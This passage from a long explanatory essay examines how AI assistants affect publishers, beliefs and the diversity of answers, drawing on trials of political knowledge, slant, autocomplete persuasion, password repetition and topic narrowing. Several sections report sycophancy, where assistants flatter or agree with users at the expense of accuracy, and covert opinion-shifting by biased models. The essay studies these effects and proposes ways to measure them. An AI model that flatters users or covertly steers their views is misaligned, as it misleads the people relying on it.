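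A company selling software, by contrast, benefits when an assistant names its product, even if nobody clicks. Small companies have the most to gain. The second market that Chen and Koudas studied was business software from little-known vendors. There, a cited third-party page that named a vendor raised the odds of ChatGPT naming it about fortyfold. For the large internet providers, the increase was about fourfold, since the model often named them from memory. If this pattern holds more widely, assistants will discourage people who write for readers and encourage those who write to sell something.

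*CHASE* (Gao, Su and colleagues, 2026) simulated what might happen if publishers learned to tailor their documents to the ranking. One language model ranked documents, another rewrote some of the losers to resemble the winners, and a third judged quality. After 20 rounds, the correlation between resemblance to the winners and quality had fallen in all six subject areas, by 0.07 on average. When the researchers gave the rewriting model random targets in three of the areas, the correlation fell much less or not at all, so rewriting alone doesn't explain the drop.

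In the simulation, however, average quality barely changed in several areas, and the documents became hardly any more alike. Unlike real publishers, the simulated ones also had a clean signal from a ranking model that never changed. *Mechanism Design for Generative Engines* (2026) also includes a defence. In its simulation, suppliers discard general advice on good writing unless it raises the chance of citation, and the platform looks for traces of their rewriting.

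Assistants that search the web seem to have a creator link, but a weaker one than feeds have. Publishers are clearly trying to influence these assistants. However, the rewards publishers get are less predictable than from feeds, and the measured evidence covers little beyond shopping and software.

### What feed metrics would and would not detect

The simplest standard measure that platforms and their critics use for feeds is views. Another is the amplification ratio, which divides an item's exposure under ranking by its exposure under a baseline. In the X study, posts from news organizations made up 11.3% of the ranked feed and 26.7% of the time-ordered one, a ratio of 0.42. The ratio for conservative posts was about 1.2. A third measure, prevalence, is the share of all views that go to rule-breaking items.

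| Feed metric | What it would detect in an assistant | What it would not detect |
|---|---|---|
| Views | A public answer that spreads, such as a Grok reply on X | The same advice in a million private answers with one reader each |
| Amplification ratio | Favour towards a website, if its share of citations exceeds its share of the pages retrieved | A slant in text the model wrote itself, since an answer has no time-ordered version |
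| Prevalence of bad items | Answers that break a written rule, such as one against helping with fraud | A misleading emphasis or omission that the rules allow |

Prevalence is probably the most misleading of these, because it seems equally suited to assistants. Suppose ten million tenants, all living in places with a free dispute service, ask an assistant in one year how to recover a deposit. Reviewers read 10,000 of the answers and find two that break a rule, perhaps by inventing a law. Prevalence is therefore 0.02%, which most companies would be pleased to report.

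Nearly all the other answers accurately advise the tenant to write to the landlord, but don't mention the dispute service. Suppose that 30% of tenants would have used the service after getting advice elsewhere, and that only 28% do after reading the assistant's answer. Then 200,000 fewer tenants use it. If half of them would have recovered $300 each, tenants lose $30 million.

About 2,000 of the ten million answers break the rules. Even if each one cost its reader the full $300, the total would be $600,000. A company that removed them all would prevent about 2% of the combined loss.

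Views and amplification ratios wouldn't reveal the problem either, but a randomized trial could. With about 8,000 tenants using the assistant and 8,000 getting advice elsewhere, researchers would have a good chance of detecting a fall from 30% to 28%.

The company could then add a rule that answers about deposits must mention the dispute service. Measured prevalence would jump from 0.02% to nearly 100%, although the answers hadn't changed. From then on, prevalence would be a good way to check whether the company had fixed the answers.

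## Testing how answers change what people believe

A trial can count how many tenants use a dispute service. Beliefs are harder to study, partly because one answer can move them in several directions. When the person who distrusted the banks asked ChatGPT whether raising interest rates really curbs inflation, the reply could have moved them toward the view of most economists, who think higher rates do lower inflation after a delay. It could also have moved them toward a slant of the model's own, such as a tendency to emphasize the costs to borrowers, or reinforced the suspicion they started with. The person came away more suspicious, which is consistent with either of the last two effects. To tell those apart, an investigator would need to know how ChatGPT answers people who trust the banks.

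### The pull toward expert opinion

The philosopher Dan Williams made a hopeful case in his March 2026 essay *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion*. Its main claim, quoted in Roper's *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, is that social media shifted influence from experts to the public, while language models are "a technocratising force" that shifts it back. Williams argues that social media helped populists mainly by exposing voters to views from outside the elite and making it easier to organise around those views, according to the summary in Hvylya's *Anti-Social Media*.

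Williams argues that AI companies have commercial reasons to avoid partisan or false answers, because they hope to profit by selling expert-level knowledge to everybody and want to avoid lawsuits and bad publicity. Williams also thinks people may accept expert opinion more readily from a machine. According to Hvylya's *LLMs as New Intelligence Bureaus*, the essay argues that a model can answer someone's particular questions and respond to their doubts patiently and without condescension. Williams concedes that expert opinion is "often biased and wrong", and that society might end up with a narrower range of views.

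John Burn-Murdoch of the Financial Times published a test of this idea on March 28. The data came from the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of American voters, as Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) notes. UnHerd (2026) describes the method in a critical article by James Rosen-Birch, an organisational scientist. Burn-Murdoch had language models play the part of users. He gave half of them opinions based on the survey and gave the other half none, then had them discuss political subjects with the major chatbots. He estimated each user's new opinion as a weighted average:

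new opinion = 0.8 × user's starting opinion + 0.2 × chatbot's response

He placed ChatGPT, Gemini and the Chinese assistant DeepSeek on the centre-left and Grok on the centre-right. He concluded that chatbots will nudge people from extreme positions toward moderate ones closer to expert opinion.

The result depends heavily on the formula, which moves each user's opinion 20% of the way toward the chatbot's response. Suppose one user starts at 90 on a hundred-point scale, another starts at 10, and a chatbot gives both a response that scores 45. Their new opinions are 81 and 17, so the gap between them shrinks from 80 points to 64. If the chatbot had echoed each user instead, the gap would have stayed at 80. The test can therefore show that chatbots' responses differ less than users' opinions do, but not how far real people would move, because Burn-Murdoch chose the 20% weight himself.

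Rosen-Birch objects that the weight has little basis. Burn-Murdoch took it from a study of models that researchers had instructed to persuade people, and most chatbots have no such instruction. Rosen-Birch also doubts that simulated users change their minds as people do, and objects that the analysis leaves out sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. The last objection seems a little unfair, since a sycophantic chatbot could have agreed with the simulated users who had opinions. But a simulated user in a short exchange may draw less flattery than a person who comes back every day.

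The word "expert" is also a problem, because if every chatbot pulled its users toward the centre-left, their opinions would converge whether or not any expert agreed. Economists can say whether higher interest rates lower inflation, but no body of experts can settle whether abortion should be legal, so convergence on questions like that is just movement toward the model's own position.

In June 2026, Brady and Finkel, Northwestern University professors who study polarization, published *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*, a reply to the Financial Times article and others like it. Their article contains both evidence and forecasts, which deserve different amounts of trust.

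They have good grounds for saying that several studies have found sycophancy in leading assistants, including on political subjects. They also point out that researchers had designed the chatbots that talked people out of conspiracy theories to challenge their users, so those results don't show what an ordinary assistant does. On advertising, they note that ChatGPT began showing ads to free users by February 2026, and that within six weeks the ads were bringing in revenue at an annualised rate of more than $100 million, with over 600 advertisers.

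Brady and Finkel forecast that advertising will make assistants flatter users more, because flattery keeps them talking, and that users will become surer of their own side and more contemptuous of the other. They offer no measurements of an assistant before and after it carried ads. They rely mainly on the history of social media, where experiments on polarization gave mixed results. OpenAI says that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers. Brady and Finkel reply that the pressure acts on design decisions, which could be true even if no advertiser ever changed an answer.

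Williams disagrees with Brady and Finkel about which commercial incentive will win, and neither side can know yet. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, a 2026 preprint, offers a third forecast, that most people will go on reading little political news and that AI is more likely to reinforce their habits than to change public opinion for long.

An experiment with real people is more useful than any of these. In *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) asked 1,147 British people to research political issues, some with a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) and the rest with an ordinary search engine. Each person researched two of four topics: climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19 policy. Everyone rated their agreement with eight true and eight false statements on a seven-point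 scale before and after the research. The two topics a person hadn't researched served as a comparison.

Looking up the statements, whether with a chatbot or search, made people believe the true ones more and the false ones less. This widened the gap in belief between true and false statements by 0.26 on the scale of the study's statistical model. The effects of chatbots and search differed by only 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.13.

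The title's "as effectively" is slightly too strong. The researchers had decided in advance to treat any difference within 0.05 of zero as negligible, but their interval extends well past that on both sides. The results are compatible with chatbots teaching people anywhere from about a third less than search to about half more. The trial does make it unlikely that these chatbots left people badly misinformed on the topics tested.

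This gives Williams some support, since people who used a chatbot did move toward the facts. But people who used search moved about as far, and Williams compares chatbots with social media. The benefit therefore depends on what the assistant replaces. In a survey that Luettgau and colleagues ran just after the 2024 British election, 36% of respondents had got political information from social media, 29% from internet search and 9% from chatbots. Switching from Google to ChatGPT may leave people about as well informed as before. They might gain a good deal if they switch from TikTok, but the trial had no social media group.

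The company Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions about the news to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). An answer with one wrong date can still leave its reader better informed, so this figure doesn't contradict the British trial. But it is a reason to check whether an assistant's answer matches expert opinion rather than assume it does.

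### The pull toward the model's own slant

Researchers have found political slants in what assistants write, and these can vary by assistant and by subject. In Forum AI's tests, the biased answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left and most of Grok's leaned right, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) found that AI summaries are usually less biased than the articles they summarise. But when a neutral article was about abortion, 10% of the summaries leaned left and 4% leaned right. For articles on gender and diversity, the figures were 14% and 3%.

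An article's source can also tilt its summary. Among neutral articles from right-leaning outlets, 9% received right-leaning summaries and 1% received left-leaning ones. So a single figure for "the model's bias" may average tilts with different causes and directions.

In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) tested whether slanted text changes readers' opinions. They had 1,912 Americans read short accounts of the Seattle General Strike of 1919, in which 65,000 workers stopped work for several days, and the student protests of 1968 that led to the first university departments of ethnic studies. Some people read Wikipedia's account, and others read one that GPT-4o had written with ordinary instructions, a liberal framing or a conservative framing. All the accounts were factually accurate. Readers then answered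 questions about related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored their opinions from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

| Account | Average opinion afterwards | Difference from Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| GPT-4o, ordinary instructions | 3.57 | +0.10 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | +0.21 |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.11 |

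(The differences come from unrounded averages.) When no one asked it to take a side, GPT-4o moved readers about half as far as it did with a deliberately liberal framing. Reviewing each answer separately would miss this kind of influence.

The effect is small, though, at about 0.14 standard deviations, and it wasn't statistically significant when Shu and colleagues looked at liberals, moderates and conservatives separately. They deliberately chose obscure events. Karell told Dolan (2026), in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, that well-known events such as the September 11 attacks would probably have shown no effect, because people already have firm opinions about them. Wikipedia may also have its own slant, so although the experiment shows that GPT-4o's accounts left people more liberal than Wikipedia's did, it doesn't show which was closer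 to neutral.

A difference of 0.10 on a scale from 1 to 5 equals 2.5 points out of 100. That is 25 times the shift per answer in the invented example, where a person gets thirteen political answers a year and each moves their opinion by a tenth of a point. But we can't multiply 2.5 by thirteen to get a yearly total, because the researchers measured opinions right after people read the accounts, and nobody knows how much of the change remained a week later.

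Two experiments on autocomplete, which offers to finish a sentence as someone types, found much larger effects. Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and others published them in Science Advances in March 2026, and *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes both. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardized testing in schools. One group had no help. A second group saw suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set to favour testing, and could accept one by pressing tab. A third group read a list of the model's arguments before writing.

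On a five-point scale, people who had the suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the model's position than people who wrote alone. The list of arguments had a weaker effect, so the suggestions seem to have done more than supply information. Even the people who accepted no suggestions, about 30%, moved toward the model's position.

In the second experiment, the researchers asked 1,097 people for their opinions weeks beforehand, so they could measure how far each person's views moved. The topics were the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, someone began an essay on the death penalty with "In my view," and the model suggested adding that it should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment. Opinions again moved toward the position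 the suggestions favored, while the control group's didn't. Warning people about the bias before or after they wrote made no difference. About three-quarters of the people who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced".

These experiments measured what happens when somebody deliberately biases a writing tool. They don't show that Gmail's suggestions favour standardized testing. Autocomplete is also a form of push delivery, because its suggestions appear unrequested while the writer is forming an argument. An answer to a question may well have less influence. Naaman told Science News that to change an election result "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania". But the shift in opinion would have to last until polling day and change votes, and neither experiment measured votes.

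The British trial shows why a test for slant needs a comparison group as well as measurements of opinion before and after. Luettgau and colleagues also asked people whether they agreed with progressive and conservative views on the four topics. Those who had researched a topic with a chatbot became more progressive about it, but those who had used a search engine moved the same way by about the same amount, so the shift wasn't peculiar to chatbots. Without the search engine group, the result would have looked like clear evidence of a left-leaning chatbot. The shift might have come from the material available online, the choice of topics or the way people think after reading about a policy.

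### The pull toward what the asker already thought

An assistant could also strengthen people's beliefs without any slant of its own, if their questions contain those beliefs and its answers follow the questions. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) investigated this in 21 studies with 9,906 participants, mostly using search engines.

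The researchers first asked people what they believed about a subject and what they would type to learn more about it. People who thought caffeine was healthy were somewhat more likely to search for its benefits, and people who thought it was unhealthy were somewhat more likely to search for its risks. The correlations between belief and search term were weak, from 0.13 to 0.24 across six topics. When people themselves chose a food or drink they were unsure about, the correlation was 0.34. Only 8% of that group said they had been trying to confirm what they already thought.

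The next studies assigned search terms at random, so any difference in opinion between the groups must have come from the search. For example, some people searched Google for "nuclear energy is good" and others for "nuclear energy is bad", and then they all gave their opinions. The differences ranged from 0.29 standard deviations for crime rates to 1.39 for nuclear energy. To check whether the search term alone was influencing people, Leung and Urminsky showed 251 people the same balanced results under different search terms, and found that opinions didn't differ between the search terms.

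In the ChatGPT study, 774 people read a reply from ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) to one of two opposed queries. The replies mentioned the other side, but this didn't cancel the effect of a one-sided query. The reply about caffeine's benefits, for instance, warned that too much causes insomnia. Readers' opinions on gas prices, crime rates and nuclear energy still differed by about half a standard deviation depending on the query. The difference was much smaller than with Google for nuclear energy, about the same for gas prices, and larger for crime rates.

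This effect is probably smaller in ordinary life, because the researchers assigned opposite queries and most people don't write such one-sided ones. In another of the studies, 751 people searched either in their own words or with a balanced term. Among those who used their own words, prior belief predicted later belief with a coefficient of 0.64. The direction of the search term accounted for 0.045 of that, or about 7%. Among those who used the balanced term, the coefficient was 0.55. Most of the persistence of belief in this study therefore had little to do with how people worded their searches.

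Evidence from real searches suggests the same. For *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (2022), Robertson, Green and colleagues had volunteers install a browser extension during the 2018 and 2020 US elections. The extension saved the results Google showed them, and the researchers also collected records of which results people followed and which sites they visited overall. They scored each news site from −1 (shared on Twitter only by Democrats) to 1 (shared only by Republicans).

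| Gap between strong Republicans and strong Democrats | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| News that Google showed them | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| Results they followed | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| All the news sites they visited | 0.206 | 0.134 |

Google showed the two groups fairly similar news, and the gap grew as people made their own choices. Differences in people's search terms, age and other characteristics largely explained the small gap in what Google showed. Robertson and colleagues conclude that users' choices mattered more than Google's algorithm.

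Google's users could choose which of ten results to read, while someone who asks ChatGPT reads one answer. This could make partisans' reading more alike, because they can no longer skip the sources they dislike. It could also make their reading less alike if the assistant infers the user's opinion from the question and writes an answer to suit it, which a list of links can't do. We can't tell which happens from Robertson and colleagues' data, because they collected it before ChatGPT existed.

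In the British trial, Luettgau and colleagues also tried to test sycophancy directly. With a further 1,711 people, they compared ordinary GPT-4o with one version instructed to support whatever the user already believed and another instructed to argue for a randomly chosen side. Neither version affected belief in true and false statements differently than ordinary GPT-4o did. Brady and Finkel's forecast looks weaker if even deliberate sycophancy makes so little difference.

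But Luettgau and colleagues report an average over all participants, in which opposite changes in belief could largely cancel out. A model that agrees with everyone makes believers more certain and doubters more doubtful, and one that argues for a random side moves some people each way. To detect these changes, the researchers would have to compare people who started on opposite sides, or people whom the model had pushed in opposite directions.

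The effect of wording seems fixable. In one of Leung and Urminsky's studies, 193 people looked up the health effects of caffeine. Some saw only the results for their own query, while others saw these alternating with results for "caffeine health risks and benefits". People who saw the mixture had more favourable beliefs about caffeine afterwards, at 4.72 on average compared with 4.22 for the rest. In another study, 793 people asked a chatbot how age affects mental abilities. One version gave the most relevant answer in about 250 words, and the other covered several perspectives in the same length. People who got the broader answer were more positive about ageing, at 3.98 compared with 3.40. People did not find the broader material less useful or relevant in either study.

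These studies show that broader material changed the average belief, but not that it made people more accurate. A broad answer would presumably make people less accurate if it gave both sides equal space when nearly all the evidence was on one side. Leaving the correction to users worked less well than giving them broader material. Asking people to imagine the results of the opposite search roughly halved the difference that one-sided search terms made, and having them do a second search of their own didn't help.

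### A procedure for testing an assistant

The easiest test to run needs no participants. The investigator chooses a question on which expert opinion is clear and writes a neutral version and two opposed ones, such as "Why does raising interest rates bring inflation down?" and "Why doesn't raising interest rates bring inflation down?" The investigator then gives each version to the assistant perhaps fifty times, always in a new conversation and with memory off, because an assistant may agree more with people it has stored more information about.

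Raters who can't see the questions then score how strongly each answer supports the claim that higher rates lower inflation, from 1 to 7. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a panel of economists would give the claim a 6, and that the answers average 6.1 for the trusting question and 4.9 for the suspicious one. Two calculations separate the pulls:

wording gap = 6.1 − 4.9 = 1.2

slant = (6.1 + 4.9) / 2 − 6 = −0.5

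The wording gap measures how much the answers shift toward the asker's view. The slant measures how far the answers are from expert opinion once the effects of the opposed wordings cancel out. The fifty repeats show how much answers to the same question vary by chance. A wording gap of 1.2 would mean little if two batches of answers to the same wording often differed by 1.

Some gap is reasonable, since a person who asks why a policy fails wants to hear about its failures. Raters should therefore also record whether each answer includes the facts that any asker needs. If the suspicious asker never learns that most economists think higher rates work, that omission matters more than the answer's tone. Questions of values, such as whether the death penalty is just, have no expert score to subtract, but the investigator can still measure the wording gap and compare the neutral answers of several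 assistants.

In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, researchers put a fixed set of more than 12,000 election questions to 12 models almost daily for about four months. Keeping the questions fixed lets an investigator change one thing at a time, but it means that nobody follows up on a strange answer.

Measuring beliefs requires a trial. A good starting point is the British design, which randomly assigns people to an assistant or a search engine and leaves some topics unresearched. It's better to ask for people's opinions a few weeks beforehand, as in the second autocomplete experiment, so that they are less likely to remember and repeat their ratings. They should also write their own questions, because assigned ones exaggerate the effect of wording. The investigator then needs to look at believers and doubters separately. The numbers below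 are invented and show average agreement, out of 100, with a claim that experts would rate 90. Half the people start as believers and half as doubters.

| | Believers | Doubters | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 80 | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| After using a search engine | 82 | 46 | 64 | 36 |
| After using an assistant that corrects people | 85 | 55 | 70 | 30 |
| After using an assistant that agrees with people | 90 | 38 | 64 | 52 |

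The agreeable assistant produces the same average as the search engine, so it would look harmless in a trial that reported only averages. The gap shows that it moves people's beliefs further apart. It also brings the believers to exactly the experts' position, so measuring how close people come to the truth isn't enough either, unless the trial includes people who start out wrong.

If the assistant agrees with the experts on a question, the trial can't distinguish movement toward the experts from movement toward the assistant's slant. The trial should therefore include some questions on which the text comparison found that the assistant and the experts differ. If people's beliefs on those questions move toward the assistant's answers and away from the experts' views, the slant caused the change.

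Google now puts AI summaries above many of its results, which affects what the search group measures. Comparing ChatGPT with Google as it is today measures what happens when people switch between current products. To measure the effect of AI answers themselves, the study has to hide the summaries. The two results may differ, so an investigator should decide beforehand which one matters. A third group that does no research would show how much opinions change without it, since people who give extreme ratings tend to give milder ones the second time they are asked.

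A trial would need about 800 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting an effect as small as the one in the history study. If people's opinions before and after the trial correlate at 0.7, adjusting for their earlier opinions cuts that number by about half. Detecting a difference of the same size between the effects on believers and on doubters would take roughly four times as many people. The researchers should also ask everyone again a month later, because an effect that has vanished by then can't add up over a year.

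A company can't run such a trial for every question, so it makes sense to run the text comparison widely and save trials for subjects where the wording gap or the slant is large. Trials are also slow compared with the pace of model releases. Companies have replaced the versions of GPT, Claude and Mistral in all these experiments with much more capable models, which may be more persuasive, more accurate or less sycophantic. If investigators keep the questions and answers from a trial, they can ask the next model the same questions and see whether its answers have changed enough to need another trial.

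## Measuring how alike the answers are

Averaging fifty answers to one question shows which way an assistant leans, but not how similar the answers are to each other. To call them correlated, an investigator needs a way to score their similarity and an estimate of how similar independent advisers' answers would be. Researchers have made much more progress on the scores than on the estimates.

### Collecting the answers

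The questions should be ones that people really ask. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) searched WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and took 26,070 questions that have many reasonable answers. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) took 117 shopping questions from WildChat and a similar collection. They warn that the people in these collections are unusually interested in technology.

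People also word the same question differently, so Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) wrote 64 versions of a question about climate solutions for *Narrowing the Horizon*. If the answers to any one wording agree but the answers to different wordings don't, a test with a single wording will make the assistant's answers look more alike than the ones its users get.

Many researchers collect fifty answers per wording, each in a new conversation, as in the test for slant. That is enough to find common behaviour but can miss rare behaviour, because something that never appears in fifty answers could still happen in up to about 6% of conversations.

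Most researchers collect answers through an API, the connection that companies offer to software developers, because it is cheaper and easier to control than the consumer app. To test whether this matters, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent each question to the app and the API within a fraction of a second of each other. On average, the two versions of ChatGPT shared only 12% of the websites they cited, and the two versions of Gemini shared 15%. The researchers couldn't confirm that the ChatGPT app and API used the same model, so they don't know why the citations differed. But an investigator who wants to know what the public sees should test the app, or at least check a sample of API answers against it.

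Finally, the investigator should test several models. When one model gives similar answers to the people who use it, they can get a second opinion by switching only if other models answer differently.

### Repetition and spread: the password test

The simplest measure is exact repetition, or how often the same answer comes up word for word. *Vibe Password Generation*, a February 2026 article by the security company Irregular, describes asking Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to generate a password 50 times, each time in a new conversation. One result was `G7$kL9#mQ2&xP4!w`, which has sixteen characters, including capitals, digits and symbols. Popular strength checkers rated a password of this kind at about 100 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of guesses an attacker needs, so a 100-bit password would take trillions of years to guess.

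Anyone reviewing that password alone would approve it. But Claude produced it in 18 of the 50 runs, and the whole list contains only 30 distinct passwords. An attacker who tried it first would succeed 36% of the time. Min-entropy expresses this in bits, using only the probability of the most common answer:

min-entropy = −log₂(0.36) ≈ 1.5 bits

On the first guess, the attacker does as well as if Claude had been choosing evenly among about three passwords.

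Shannon entropy, usually just called entropy, takes account of the whole list:

entropy = −Σ (share of each answer × log₂ of that share)

For Irregular's list this comes to about 4.0 bits. Raising 2 to that power gives the effective number of answers, so the list is as spread out as one with 16 equally common passwords. Fifty runs will have missed many of Claude's rarer passwords, so the true entropy is probably higher, but a random password of that length would have about 98 bits.

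Irregular's own estimate of 27 bits is far too high for Claude's passwords. The company added up the entropy of each character position as if the characters were independent, but in Claude's passwords the first few characters largely determine the rest. That estimate implies that an attacker needs roughly a hundred million guesses, but the first guess works more than a third of the time.

The 36% comes from only 50 runs, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 24% to 50%. Temperature, a setting that controls how often the software picks less likely fragments of text, made little difference within the range that Anthropic allows. Irregular mostly used 0.7, but at the maximum of 1.0 the same password still appeared twice in ten runs.

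GitGuardian, a company that searches code for leaked passwords, later ran a larger test with 40 models and 200 passwords from each. Only 35% of Claude Opus 4.6's passwords were unique, compared with 60% in Irregular's list. The share of unique answers falls as the sample grows, because a model runs out of new ones. Shares are therefore comparable only between samples of the same size, and this drop doesn't show that Claude got worse. The two companies' set-ups must also have differed in another way. More than half of Irregular's passwords began with a capital G, while GitGuardian's Claude Opus passwords all began with a lowercase letter, so the best guess from Irregular's list would have matched none of them.

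Counting exact repeats can also miss similarity completely. In GitGuardian's test, OpenAI's GPT-5 models never produced the same password twice, but 52% of GPT-5.2's passwords contained the pair "7!". Irregular used the model's own probabilities to measure the entropy of one 20-character password from GPT-5.2. The password appeared to have 120 bits of entropy but had only about 20, so guessing it would take roughly a million tries.

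### Similarity of meaning

Longer answers rarely match word for word, so researchers compare their meanings. They use an embedding model, a program that turns each text into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and near 0 if the texts are unrelated.

Jiang and colleagues collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 questions. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same question had an average similarity above 0.8. Random pairs from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Different models' answers to the same question were also similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked to describe a line of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the words "Elevate your iPhone with our".

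The paper's best-known example is a plot of 1,250 metaphors about time. Most of them are in a large cluster around "time is a river", and a smaller cluster contains variations on "time is a weaver".

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) checked this example and found that the two clusters are largely a product of the plot. The plot shows the embeddings in two dimensions, which captured only 25–41% of the variation when they repeated the experiment. They then used a language model to label what each of 2,150 answers from the original study compared time to. Rivers appeared in 90% of the answers and weaving in 3%.

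So one metaphor dominated and many others appeared rarely. This corrects the description but hardly makes the models look more original. Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 new answers from 15 more recent models, and 80% of those mentioned a river. The effective number of metaphors was 6.2, mainly because some models offered several to choose from. Among the 617 answers that settled on one metaphor, it was 1.9. But time was an unusually favourable example for the original paper, because answers about it were among the least varied across the twelve topics they tried.

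Their criticism of the baseline is more important. The original study's random pairing might match a blurb for an invented religion with a paragraph about doubling the oxygen in the air. Any two answers to the same question will be more alike than that, whoever writes them. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore looked at pairs that answered the same question with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The typical similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8.

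In the original study, 61% of pairs answering the same question scored above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to add variety. That is two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. This excess is the effect that survives the reanalysis, and it is much smaller than the contrast between 0.8 and 0.1 suggests. (Schaeffer and colleagues quote a version of *Artificial Hivemind* that makes strong claims. Another version is more careful, and describes the random pairs as a reference for the scale, "not a matched baseline".)

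Neither study measured how alike people's answers would be. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so a thousand human writers might well do it too. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small online pilot with paid participants, but didn't use the answers because they suspected that language models had written most of them. Anyone who wants a human baseline now may have to watch people write, or use texts from before chatbots were common.

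The two papers also disagree about remedies. Jiang and colleagues tried min-p sampling, which changes how the software picks each fragment of text, and found that the answers stayed similar. The version of their paper that Schaeffer and colleagues quote concludes that the solution had to come from training. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that the failure of one sampling method is weak evidence about other methods, and that there was never good evidence that min-p increases variety. Jiang and colleagues also didn't test a change in training.

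Schaeffer and colleagues instead tried rewording the request, for example by telling the model it was a poet who avoids clichés. The embeddings spread out considerably. Among the answers the labelling model could classify, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas didn't rise significantly, and the share of answers the model couldn't classify roughly doubled. Nobody checked whether the new metaphors were any good. Rewording seems to make the cliché less common but may not supply many new ideas.

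### Finding out which topics disappear

A similarity score can't show what is missing from the answers. Peter and colleagues measured this for climate change by counting topics. They put each of their 64 wordings to 29 models 50 times, which gave 92,800 answers. A language model extracted the key terms, and the researchers sorted them into 48 topics.

The study used base models as its baseline. These have learned to predict text but haven't yet been trained to be assistants. Comparing a base model with the finished assistant from the same family shows what the later training changed. The assistants' answers were less varied overall than the base models' answers. They mentioned renewable energy far more often, and social and political change or alternative economic systems less often.

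The paper reports that the odds of mentioning renewable energy were about 45 times as high for large assistants as for small base models. This doesn't mean the assistants mentioned it 45 times as often. If a base model mentioned it in 10% of its answers, the odds would be 1 to 9. Multiplying those odds by 45 gives 5 to 1, or 83% of answers, which is about eight times as often.

The narrowing also differed between models. Nuclear power became rarer in the open models after the later training, but four commercial models, mostly cheap and fast versions such as GPT-5-Nano, mentioned it much more often. The researchers found a similar loss of variety when they asked about poverty and homelessness, with universal basic income becoming more common in the answers and reform of landlords' practices becoming rarer.

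Many of the prompts asked for the "best" or "most promising" solution in a single sentence, which leaves room for only one or two topics. Longer answers might include some of the topics that disappeared. A base model is also a poor guide to what an answer should contain, because it learned bad ideas along with good ones. The method can show that a topic has become rarer, but judging whether that is a loss takes someone who knows the subject.

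### How lists can vary while the names stay the same

Shopping advice seems to contradict all this. Search Engine Journal's *AI Recommendations Change With Nearly Every Query* describes a test by the research company SparkToro, which ran prompts 2,961 times. The chance that ChatGPT or Google's AI search would give the same list of brands twice was below one in a hundred.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues also found a lot of variation when they asked each of their 117 questions three times. They compared lists by Jaccard overlap, which is the number of products two lists share divided by the number of distinct products across both. It is 1 for identical lists and 0 for lists with nothing in common. It averaged 0.18 for ChatGPT, 0.29 for Gemini and 0.42 for Google's AI Overviews. Two ChatGPT lists differed from each other about as much as a ChatGPT list differed from an AI Overview. These figures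 are somewhat too low, because "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" counted as different products.

In *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations*, Malthouse, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked each of six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic 40 times for up to five brands of cordless drill. DeWalt, Milwaukee, Makita, Bosch and Ryobi appeared in all 240 lists. Craftsman and Black+Decker, which are also large brands, never appeared. When the models were asked about cat food, five cat food brands also appeared every time.

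Both kinds of result can be true at once. Five brands can appear in 120 different orders, so if the order were random, two lists of the same five brands would match in order less than 1% of the time. With a slightly larger pool, the names vary too. If an assistant picks five brands at random from a pool of ten, there are 252 possible sets. Two people will almost never get the same set, and the average Jaccard overlap is only 0.35, even though nobody is ever shown a brand outside those ten.

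Malthouse and colleagues turned web search off and counted brands, while Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues left it on and counted individual products. If one answer lists three Samsung phones and another lists three different Samsung phones, the answers have no products in common but recommend the same brand.

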